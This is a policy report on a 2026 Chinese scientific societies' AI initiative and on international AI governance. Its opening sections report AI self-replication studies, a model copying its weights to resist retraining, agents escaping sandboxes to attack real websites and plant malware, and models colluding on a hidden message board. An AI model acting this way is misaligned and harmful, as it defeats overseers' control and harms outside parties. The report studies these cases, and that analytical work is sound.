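| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 12 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 16 | 27% | 33% |

Air and colleagues exclude refusals when they report success rates. This makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which declined in 46 of 82 runs even though the researchers had explicitly told it to go ahead. Excluding refusals is right for measuring ability, because a criminal can rephrase a request until the model agrees, or remove the safety training from an open-weight model. But a measure of the model's inclination should include them.

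In a separate run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy made another on a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy made a third on a machine in India. This took two hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain. Because every copy can start another, people trying to regain control would have to find and disable all of them.

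The servers were easy targets. Each had a single simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where a real company would rarely leave them. The agent did not have to find its target, which had the expensive graphics processors that such a model needs. Air and colleagues say that finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle, which they did not test. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected far less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about AI acting by itself.

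In October 2026 Anthropic said that small models might be only months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). If that is right, finding servers with graphics processors would no longer be an obstacle for a self-copying system.

As evidence of inclination, Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models tried to copy their weights without being directly told to. In one, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 per cent of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5 per cent.

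### Escapes in 2026

The evidence on escape changed most during the year, and part of it came from unplanned incidents. In the first, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency, according to the news report *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026), which dates the discovery to March. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) identifies the model as an agent called ROME and confirms that its task authorised neither action. It cites an account from 2025, so the event may be older than the press coverage. Either way, the societies could have known about it when they wrote their text.

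A second case became public six days before the initiative, when Anthropic released the *System Card* (2026), or test report, for its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm and near misses, Anthropic had tested an earlier version of the model by telling it to get out of a closed environment and contact a researcher. It did both and then, without being asked, posted information about how it got out on several public websites. Anthropic said the model had not reached its own weights or the company's internal systems.

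*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for policymakers by the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights what a capable model does when it has a hard goal, some freedom and imperfect limits. The next incidents fit that description. In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor could find software flaws without the usual safeguards. The models escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models and code.

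On 5 August the British institute and OpenAI disclosed more cases. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) described one case in which an agent used false identities to plant malware and another in which an agent broke into a real website.

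These incidents fall between instructed and spontaneous behaviour, because the testers had asked the models to hack, but not to hack these targets. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade and worked on its replication study, argued that OpenAI's models understood that the company did not want them to leave the sandbox, and left anyway. A more cautious reading is that the models pursued the task by any route that worked and the sandbox failed to contain them.

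Hsiao (2026), in *Lab self-investigations show AI agents improvising past their own guardrails*, also notes that the incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic happened in internal testing with reduced safeguards or none. Developers test this way to find out the most a model can do, so the incidents provide little evidence of how often a product on sale would behave like this. But the complaint that earlier tests used artificial targets does not apply here, because the models attacked live systems that belonged to other people.

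One case bears more directly on loss of control. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test began to cheat together and exchanged notes on a hidden message board, and that staff did not notice for weeks. *Holding Agents Accountable* describes what seems to be the same case and leaves open whether the agents or OpenAI's test setup was at fault. Either way, OpenAI could have stopped the models at any time but did not know that it needed to.

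### Whether "potential" was the right word

The societies used "potential" to set these three risks apart from existing ones such as disinformation and leaks of private data. In April 2026 the word fairly described the danger self-replication posed to the public, but it understated what models could already do. Fudan had shown sixteen months earlier that models could copy themselves on instruction, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were on the market before the initiative. In May, Palisade showed that models could also break into an undefended server and install a copy there. None of the studies or incidents above involves a system that spread across other people's computers of its own accord, so "potential" still fits that danger.

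The societies' classification of autonomous escape was already doubtful in April, given the Alibaba case, and is now out of date. Models have left their test environments and attacked outsiders several times, so the societies would have good reason to move escape to their list of existing risks. This applies only to escapes in which the model reaches outside systems but keeps running on its developer's machines. None of these reports describes a model that copied its own weights out.

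Loss of control has so far been partial and temporary. Developers overlooked or failed to contain what their systems did, but could still switch them off. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for measures "to forestall loss of control" in a July 2026 speech. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes the speech in a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

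## How the initiative was received and how it compares with other scientists' appeals

The 13 April English report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the initiative's points on human wellbeing, security, equal participation and public education. It quoted the objection to "small circles" but not the rest of that sentence, about the needs of developing countries and vulnerable groups. It also left out the request for a UN body and all three systemic risks, including loss of control, and ended with the boycott of NeurIPS, so the initiative read mainly as a protest against exclusion. Jiang's report in China Daily the next day listed the three risks and the UN body but did not mention the boycott.

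There was little other coverage in English. The CADE project and Digital Watch, a news service of the Diplo foundation, published short digests, and a few trade sites reported on the initiative. CoinGeek, which covers blockchain, took its quotation from Xinhua and described CAST as non-governmental, although the Communist Party leads it. *Chinese Science Groups Champion Global AI Governance and Oppose Tech Hegemony* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Nemko Digital, has "16 nations" in its web address instead of sixteen societies. It also describes the initiative as balancing sovereignty against "democratic values, and human rights", neither of which the societies mention.

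None of this coverage mentions a reply from a foreign government or from the field's large international societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), IEEE and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The lack of reported replies is less surprising because the Chinese societies had not given these governments or organizations a way to sign the text.

Foreign scientists did take part in a later appeal from Beijing. Scientists and organisations from many countries issued the Beijing Science Declaration on 21 October 2026, at a Beijing meeting of the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies. According to China News Service, they called for responsible AI to help with problems that all countries share.

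### The comments from Tsinghua

The only experts quoted on the initiative in April were two Tsinghua University professors who supported it. Liang Zheng, who studies science policy, told Xinhua that scientific groups should build consensus, define boundaries and offer solutions. In comments that Digital Watch summarised, he said governance was not keeping pace with technology and the gap in ability between countries was widening, which made broad agreement harder to reach.

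Cui Yong, a specialist in computer networks, raised three problems with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user: who is responsible when a machine makes its own decision, how to stop criminals from using agents for telephone fraud and other crimes, and how to prevent private data from leaking across borders when many agents are connected. If a traveller's agent sent passport details to a hotel's agent in another country and the details leaked, the traveller, the hotel and the developers of both agents could blame one another, and the two countries might have different rules on who is liable.

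Cui discussed AI agents and legal liability for their actions, which the initiative does not mention. Neither professor is reported to have discussed self-replication or autonomous escape.

### The Elders' declaration

On 27 March 2026, the day CAST announced its measures against NeurIPS, The Elders published *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The Elders are a group of former statesmen and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007. Sixteen people signed the declaration, five of them former presidents or prime ministers. The others included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Cynthia Dwork, the journalist Maria Ressa and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. The only signatory working in China was Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

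The signatories identify three urgent areas. The first is peace and security. They say that armed forces are putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic. The second is the rule of law and human rights, where they list mass surveillance, discrimination and political disinformation. The third is the environment, because data centres use so much electricity and water.

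They want governments to regulate companies so that profit does not come before public safety. They reject the arguments that the technology moves too fast for regulation, that companies can regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more. They also call for a more inclusive global dialogue based on scientific research. They give the United Nations "an essential role" but do not ask for a new UN body.

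The Chinese societies also wanted scientific evidence, wide participation and a role for the UN. But they did not mention weapons, surveillance, the environmental harm of AI, or companies, which were the main target of The Elders. The Elders did not mention loss of control, even though Bengio and Russell have warned about it for years. A joint text contains what its signatories can agree to publish, so it is a poor guide to what each of them fears most. Members of the Chinese societies may likewise be more or less worried about loss of control than their text suggests.

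### The meeting on Capitol Hill

The third appeal was a public discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026 (30 April in Beijing). It lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat from AI* (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal took part, and Zeng Yi and Xue Lan joined online from China. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Liang Zheng also works.

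Sanders asked Tegmark, Krueger and Zeng about human extinction, a subject the societies had not raised, and all three said that prominent warnings about it were not exaggerated. Tegmark put the risk that unregulated AI would end civilisation well above 20 per cent, and Krueger put the danger above 50 per cent if nobody acted. Zeng gave no figure, but said that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from causing a catastrophe, according to the transcript published with Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked Xue instead about the international response to the dangers of AI, which Xue called fragmented and not effective enough.

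Zeng also explained how people could lose control, which the societies had not done. In his account, people hand decisions to AI systems and then fail to notice whether, when or how they should step in, partly because the systems process information too quickly. He added that a mathematical guarantee of complete safety might be impossible, and cited the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. This argument is loose, because their theorems rule out a general method that works for every program, but not a proof about a particular program.

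Among the speakers, Krueger thought that superintelligence built with current methods would probably drive humans extinct. Zeng disagreed and hoped that an AI with real understanding could become "super altruistic". He called AI a mirror of human behaviour because his institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for each.

They also proposed different remedies. Tegmark wanted AI companies to meet safety standards before selling a product, as drug companies must, and Krueger wanted the development of superintelligence to stop. Xue wanted the United States and China to work together on safety standards and technology and to help poorer countries get access to AI. According to Tsinghua's own record, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he also asked for "protocols for emergencies". Zeng said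 that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed concrete measures. He did not mention the societies' initiative, but the same criticism can fairly be made of it.

| | The Elders' declaration | The initiative | The Capitol Hill meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 27 March | 13 April | 29 April in Washington |
| Participants | 16 individuals, one working in China | 16 organisations under CAST | A US senator and four researchers, two of them in China |
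| Main risks | Weapons, surveillance, disinformation, environmental damage | Disinformation, misuse and data leaks now, loss of control as a potential risk | Superintelligence beyond human control, extinction |
| Main audience | Governments | Researchers and their institutions | US politicians and the public |
| Main requests | Regulation of companies, inclusive global dialogue | Ethics review, joint research, progress towards a UN body | Cooperation between the US and China on safety, binding standards for companies |

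The meeting attracted official American attention, which the initiative had not. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders beforehand for "inviting foreign nationals" to advise the United States on regulating AI. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. The Washington Post published an editorial against Sanders's proposal, and Fox News accused him of "cozying up" to Chinese officials. This reaction was to two professors appearing by video link, so an American society that endorsed a Party-led federation's text would probably have faced harsher criticism.

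### Did the societies speak for themselves?

Zeng told the Washington audience that scientists need "a very independent role" so they can speak the truth regardless of who benefits. The sixteen organisations were less independent than that. CAST organised the drafting, its national societies must carry out its decisions, and most of the text restates government policy. A sceptic would therefore say that the initiative reveals little about what Chinese researchers believe.

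The initiative's mention of loss of control does not refute the sceptic, because the government had already spoken about the danger. The government's 2023 initiative left it out, but three months earlier China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, had warned the Security Council that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people should keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Chinese technical standards bodies had also written about loss of control since 2024. A society whose members thought the danger was science fiction could therefore have signed the text without any political risk.

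In two briefings that include Zhang's remarks, MIRI makes the opposite kind of inference, treating statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that China wants to coordinate on AI. Neither briefing mentions the initiative. The April edition could not have, since MIRI dated its web version 6 April, a week before the initiative came out. The July edition quotes Zeng and Xue from the Capitol Hill meeting, but not the societies' text, which was published sixteen days before that meeting.

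MIRI's method has an obvious weakness, because its briefings list only encouraging statements and leave out contrary evidence, such as the many official plans to spread AI quickly through the economy. MIRI also campaigns for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for willing partners. Still, MIRI's reasoning could apply to the initiative. Yao, Xue and Zeng come up repeatedly in discussions of Chinese concern about AI, and all three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of the most advanced AI. The initiative came from a different group, which included societies for instruments, graphics and journal editing that have no particular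 reputation for work on AI risk.

The mention of loss of control is weaker evidence that the drafters were worried if the societies would probably have included it anyway. Suppose an observer initially thinks the drafters were equally likely to be worried or unworried, and assumes that worried drafters would always name the risk. If unworried drafters would also have named it nine times in ten, because policy documents did, the mention raises the probability that they were worried only from 50 to 53 per cent. If unworried drafters would have named it three times in ten, the probability rises to 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the sceptic and MIRI disagree largely about which case is closer to the truth.

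Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, accepts that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some repeat messages they have been told to promote. But it argues that experts have considerable room to speak where the leadership has no clear opinion, and that their choice of subject is some indication of what they think. By April 2026 loss of control was a safe subject in China, but nothing in the main international texts obliged the societies to include it, so their choice to do so is some evidence that they consider it important.

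The essay also argues that the scientists it covers were probably not putting on a show for foreigners, because most of them were speaking in Chinese to audiences in China. This reasoning applies less well to the initiative, since CAST's release came with an official English translation. But a member society also recommended the initiative to Chinese science teachers, so it was not aimed only at foreigners.

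The initiative is good evidence that Chinese scientific institutions now regard loss of control as a respectable subject. A researcher who wants to study self-replication can now cite the societies when applying for support. The initiative is weak evidence, however, of how many of the societies' members worry about loss of control.

An observer learns more from individuals who go beyond official policy. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary. In February 2026 Zeng argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator. China Daily published the interview as *Superintelligence development*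 (2026), with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline, and added that the views were not necessarily its own.

Even these statements need checking against what the speakers do. Logogram notes that Huang's academy has produced little safety research despite his warnings. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose director Zhou Bowen wants AI safety and capability to advance at the same rate, has one of the largest safety programmes in China.

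### What surveys can add

A survey could show what ordinary researchers think without relying on federations or famous scientists to speak for them, but the available surveys provide little information about China. The largest is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), for which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. About 8 per cent of the respondents who named a country, some 300 people, worked in China. The questionnaire was only in English, and the published results do not give the answers from China separately.

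One question asked what single thing worried researchers most about AI. The researchers sorted the answers by topic, and one answer could count under as many as three:

| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

If Chinese researchers have the same concerns as other researchers, the initiative's list of existing risks, with disinformation and abuse near the top, is closer to their main worries than its list of potential risks. But the question only measures which risks researchers worry about most, so someone who worries most about fraud may also think that AI could escape human control.

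The wording of survey questions matters a great deal here. Krueger told the Capitol Hill audience that in several surveys most experts gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. O'Donovan and colleagues object to a well-known survey of this type, with 2,778 respondents, because it asked researchers to forecast an outcome they had no special ability to predict. Their own survey used an open question, which avoids this problem but cannot measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

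Two smaller studies suggest that worry about extreme risks may be less common in China. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community described widespread doubt there that AI would soon improve itself at runaway speed. One said that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. This evidence is second-hand, and the study calls its international comparisons speculative.

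The other study, *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), covers 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, who were questioned in April 2024. Eighty per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. In another version of the results, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the students ranked AI last among possible threats to human existence, but 85 per cent wanted the government to regulate it. Many of these students will not become AI researchers, but their answers show that people can support regulation without expecting a catastrophe.

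Both the student survey and the one by O'Donovan and colleagues predate Fudan University's first self-replication experiments and the escapes of 2026. Chinese researchers may have become more worried since then.

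## International AI governance bodies from April to December 2026

When the societies asked for an international AI governance body within the UN framework, the UN was already setting up a panel of scientists and an annual meeting on AI, though neither can regulate anyone. China was also preparing its own organisation, WAICO, outside the UN. In July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, and in November China became the first to ratify it.

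### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Both UN mechanisms go back to a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in 2023 to advise on AI. One of them was Zeng Yi, who later signed The Elders' declaration. In September 2024 the group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and days later UN members committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. The group also considered an international AI agency that could monitor countries and enforce rules, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear material. It did not recommend founding one yet, but thought governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

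The General Assembly set the rules for both on 26 August 2025, in a resolution adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as government representatives. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation.

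The panel's task is to summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses. Its yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists can tell governments how strong the evidence on self-replication is, but not which laws to pass. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly reviews published research and does none of its own.

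On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members by 117 votes to 2, over strong US objections (LexisNexis, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. In the Fudan report on governance trends, Yao praises the panel's range of regions and disciplines and sees it as a sign that researchers from Asia, Africa and South America are gaining influence in the field.

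The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments, companies, researchers and civil organisations compare experience on subjects such as safety, human rights, open-source software and the gap in AI capacity between countries. The co-chairs summarise the discussion, but governments do not negotiate binding rules. The Dialogue launched in New York in September 2025 and held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. According to Yao, participants discussed the panel's work so far, and a more detailed report and a meeting in New York should follow in 2027.

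If a company found that its model had copied itself to an outside server, an incident like those the societies warned about, and published the details, the panel could include them in its next report and governments could discuss them at the next Dialogue. But the panel could not demand the company's records or send anyone to examine the model, and the Dialogue could not order the company to stop. The early warning and joint response that the societies wanted to "explore" would need a body that could receive reports at any time of year and act on them.

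Yao nevertheless sees the two mechanisms as part of a broader strengthening of the UN's role. In early 2025 the UN made its technology envoy's office a permanent office for digital and emerging technologies. In December 2025 the General Assembly gave permanent status to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual public meeting that had been temporary for twenty years. These changes give the UN more staff and more regular meetings on technology, but no authority over AI developers.

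### The founding agreement of WAICO

On 17 June 2026 the Chinese government released a white paper on global governance. At the press conference, Foreign Minister Wang Yi announced that China was speeding up preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties to join. Zhou Haibing, a deputy head of China's planning agency, repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026) does not report that either man called for a governing body at the UN, although the societies had done so two months earlier.

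Wang signed the agreement for China on 16 July, with Guterres present. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists more practical aims in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These include wider access to AI technology and services, and the promotion of safe and ethical AI.

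These aims are close to those deputy foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu had outlined a year earlier. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the ministry's reasons for the proposal were to spread the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between countries and answer the wishes of the "Global South" (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

The ministry's summary of the agreement omits WAICO's organs, voting rules and budget, and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to enter into force. The voting rules matter most because WAICO is supposed to give all countries an equal say. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend mainly on capital, and China has about a quarter of them, enough to block the biggest decisions. Either model would fit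 the ministry's phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits".

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) calls WAICO the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind. This is fair if it means a separate organisation, founded by treaty, that works only on AI. A group of mostly rich democracies started the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, but it had no treaty of its own and later merged its work with that of the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, but the treaty did not create a new organisation.

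### Members and ratification

The first 29 signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The Foreign Ministry named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which cites Reuters, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries.

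*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. Added to the original 29, they make 37, but in November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members. Either another country signed later, or the ministry had left China out of the 29. The ministry's July summary is ambiguous about whether the 29 include China, because it reports Wang's signature in a separate sentence, but Xinhua's report clearly includes China.

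WAICO's 38 member countries make up about a fifth of the UN's membership. They include governments hostile to the United States, such as Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, but also large developing countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Vietnam. The United States is not a member. Apart from China, none of the members named above has a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers to build the most advanced AI.

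Signing a treaty of this kind usually expresses a country's intention to join, and ratification makes the commitment binding once the treaty is in force. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, at a session covered in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Xinhua also published the full text of the decision, a single sentence approving the agreement of 16 July.

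Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify. He promised to move WAICO towards operating as a working institution (实体化运行) and to focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. Xinhua's report of his remarks also uses the term "preparing to establish" (筹建), so WAICO was still being set up in November, four months after Xi Jinping announced its creation.

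In a commentary on 15 November, *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), the state newspaper Economic Daily praised China for responding "with the fastest action". China moved faster on the International Organization for Mediation, a Chinese-led body in Hong Kong. It ratified that body's convention within a month of the signing in May 2025, and the organisation opened that October. The longer wait for WAICO may simply be due to the legislature's calendar.

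### Xi's speech of 17 July

Xi opened the World AI Conference the day after the signing. He described WAICO's founding as a major Chinese response to the call of the Global South and "an important milestone in the history of AI development". China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), an admiring commentary in a state magazine, sums up the speech in four points.

The first was openness, including support for open-source AI. The second was awareness of risk. Xi repeated the 2023 formula that AI must always remain under human control, and also objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. That objection is a familiar Chinese complaint about export controls. Xi thus treated American chip restrictions and the dangers of AI as parts of one security question, though a government that accepted his warning about human control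 might well reject his objection to the restrictions.

His third point was respect for different civilisations, and his fourth was multilateralism with the UN at the centre. In the fourth, he warned against a "new historical injustice in AI", a phrase that links unequal access to AI to the history of countries that industrialised late or under colonial rule.

Unlike the societies, Xi gave figures for his promises. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It would help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system. It would also build AI application centres with six regional or international groups: the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American and Caribbean group CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS group of large emerging economies.

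Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, welcomed the training figure as "a real number, one that will have to be met". Divided evenly over the period, though, it comes to 1,000 places a year for more than a hundred developing countries, or fewer than ten each. The benefit would depend largely on the length of the courses, since ten engineers who spent a year learning to test models could help a small country set up a regulator, but a one-week seminar would not prepare ten officials to do so.

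Kerimi's comment appears in CGTN's *Does AI Governance Need a “Circle of Friends”?* (2026), a selection of mostly enthusiastic remarks by guests at a Chinese forum. These remarks are poor evidence of foreign opinion in general. Xinhua and China Today likewise quote praise from the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, who were guests at the opening ceremony.

### Whether WAICO belongs to the UN

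An organisation can belong to the UN system in several ways. The General Assembly can create a body, as it did with the scientific panel. States can also found an organisation by separate treaty and then link it to the UN by formal agreement. The World Health Organization became a specialised agency in this way, with its own members and budget. The IAEA has a looser agreement but reports to the General Assembly and, where necessary, to the Security Council.

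WAICO has taken only the first step on the treaty route. Its members founded it themselves, and the official summaries describe it as independent and mention no agreement with the UN. It has promised to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but any regional alliance could do the same without becoming a UN body. WAICO is therefore currently separate from the UN, though it could form closer ties by negotiating a relationship agreement, as the IAEA did soon after it was founded in 1957.

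| | UN scientific panel | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | The same resolution | Agreement signed in Shanghai, July 2026 |
| Participants | 40 experts | Governments, companies, researchers and civil organisations | 38 founding member states by November 2026 |
| Main work | Yearly review of research | Yearly policy discussion | Cooperation, access to AI and training |
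| Legal tie to the UN | Part of the UN | Part of the UN | None in the official summaries |
| State in late 2026 | In office, fuller report due in 2027 | First meeting over, next due in New York in 2027 | Signed, with China the first to ratify |

Chinese officials present the arrangement as a division of labour, in which the UN remains the main channel and WAICO gives developing countries practical help they lack. Yao calls WAICO a key platform for cooperation with the Global South. Guterres lent this account some support by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Neither remark gives WAICO a place in the UN, and because Guterres wants every country involved, he has good reason to encourage any large group that offers training.

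The Economic Daily commentary argues that AI governance is badly fragmented and that developing countries have too little representation in it. A new organisation with many developing members improves their representation but may worsen the fragmentation. A ministry in a small country now has to follow the Dialogue, the older work on AI at the UN's telecommunications and education agencies, and WAICO. In a declaration that Yao cites, BRICS leaders opposed fragmented and duplicated AI governance and called the UN the core of the system. At least five BRICS members (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran) have since signed the WAICO agreement.

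The UN Environment Programme uses AI for environmental monitoring, and its chief digital officer, Golestan Sally Radwan, told CGTN that it hoped for an invitation to take part in WAICO, which so far was "mainly between countries". She spoke favourably of the project and thought more cooperation was needed. Her hope for an invitation suggests that the founders had not yet given UN agencies a settled role, and that WAICO was probably not designed to work through the UN.

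WAICO is most likely to compete with the UN over money for training and over technical rules. If WAICO and the international standards bodies recommended different ways of testing the safety of a medical AI system, a Tanzanian hospital buying a Chinese system with WAICO's help would have a practical reason to follow WAICO's recommendation. Over time, such purchases could make a standard common in many countries without a UN vote. This could result from the plan to bring members' rules closer together, but WAICO has not operated long enough for anyone to observe it. There is little to compete over yet on the most dangerous AI systems, because the UN has no body that inspects or licenses them.

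WAICO thus does not meet the societies' request for a body established within the UN framework, at least in its present form. The panel and the Dialogue are within that framework, but their role is to inform and discuss, not to govern. Yao does not make a new governing body central to the solution either. The Fudan report advises lower expectations of any single global framework. It suggests that countries first agree on "red lines" for intolerable risks, such as a systemic loss of control over highly autonomous systems, and develop a code of conduct through existing UN bodies, including those for telecommunications and outer space. These agreements would be easier to negotiate than a new organisation, but the existing bodies have no mandate to examine an AI laboratory.

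### The American position

The US government opposes governing AI through the UN. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. At the February vote, the American delegate objected to the scientific panel as an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection goes further than Kratsios's, since the panel has no control over AI and is not allowed to recommend particular policies.

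The United States supported China's UN resolution on capacity building in July 2024, under President Biden. But President Trump's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 accuses several international bodies of promoting burdensome rules, and promises to counter Chinese influence in them. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, so a new UN agency of any kind would have been unlikely to win American support.

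The Trump administration has instead turned to companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general), a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

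The accord and the societies' initiative are both voluntary, but the accord involves the companies that build the most capable American models, which the initiative does not mention. An auditor inside OpenAI could learn things that the UN panel would not see. But the accord gives other countries no say, so a Kenyan or Indonesian official worried about an American model has to rely on the company, its auditor and the White House.

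The General Assembly can create a UN body for AI despite American opposition, because no country has a veto there. But such a body could not inspect laboratories in California without American consent, and WAICO could not inspect laboratories in a non-member country without that country's consent. A UN body without the United States could still train regulators, collect accident reports and write model laws. Control over the most capable systems, the societies' chief condition for safe development, would require both the United States and China to accept foreign scrutiny of their companies. It is unclear whether China would agree, because neither its 2023 initiative nor the official summary of the WAICO agreement includes inspections.

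### Which events followed from the initiative

These developments would most likely have happened without the initiative. China had proposed WAICO nine months before the societies wrote their text, and repeated the commitment in its new Five-Year Plan in March. The General Assembly had appointed the scientific panel in February and had set the Geneva meeting in its resolution of August 2025. Xi's offer of training places continued a policy that began with the 2024 capacity-building plan.

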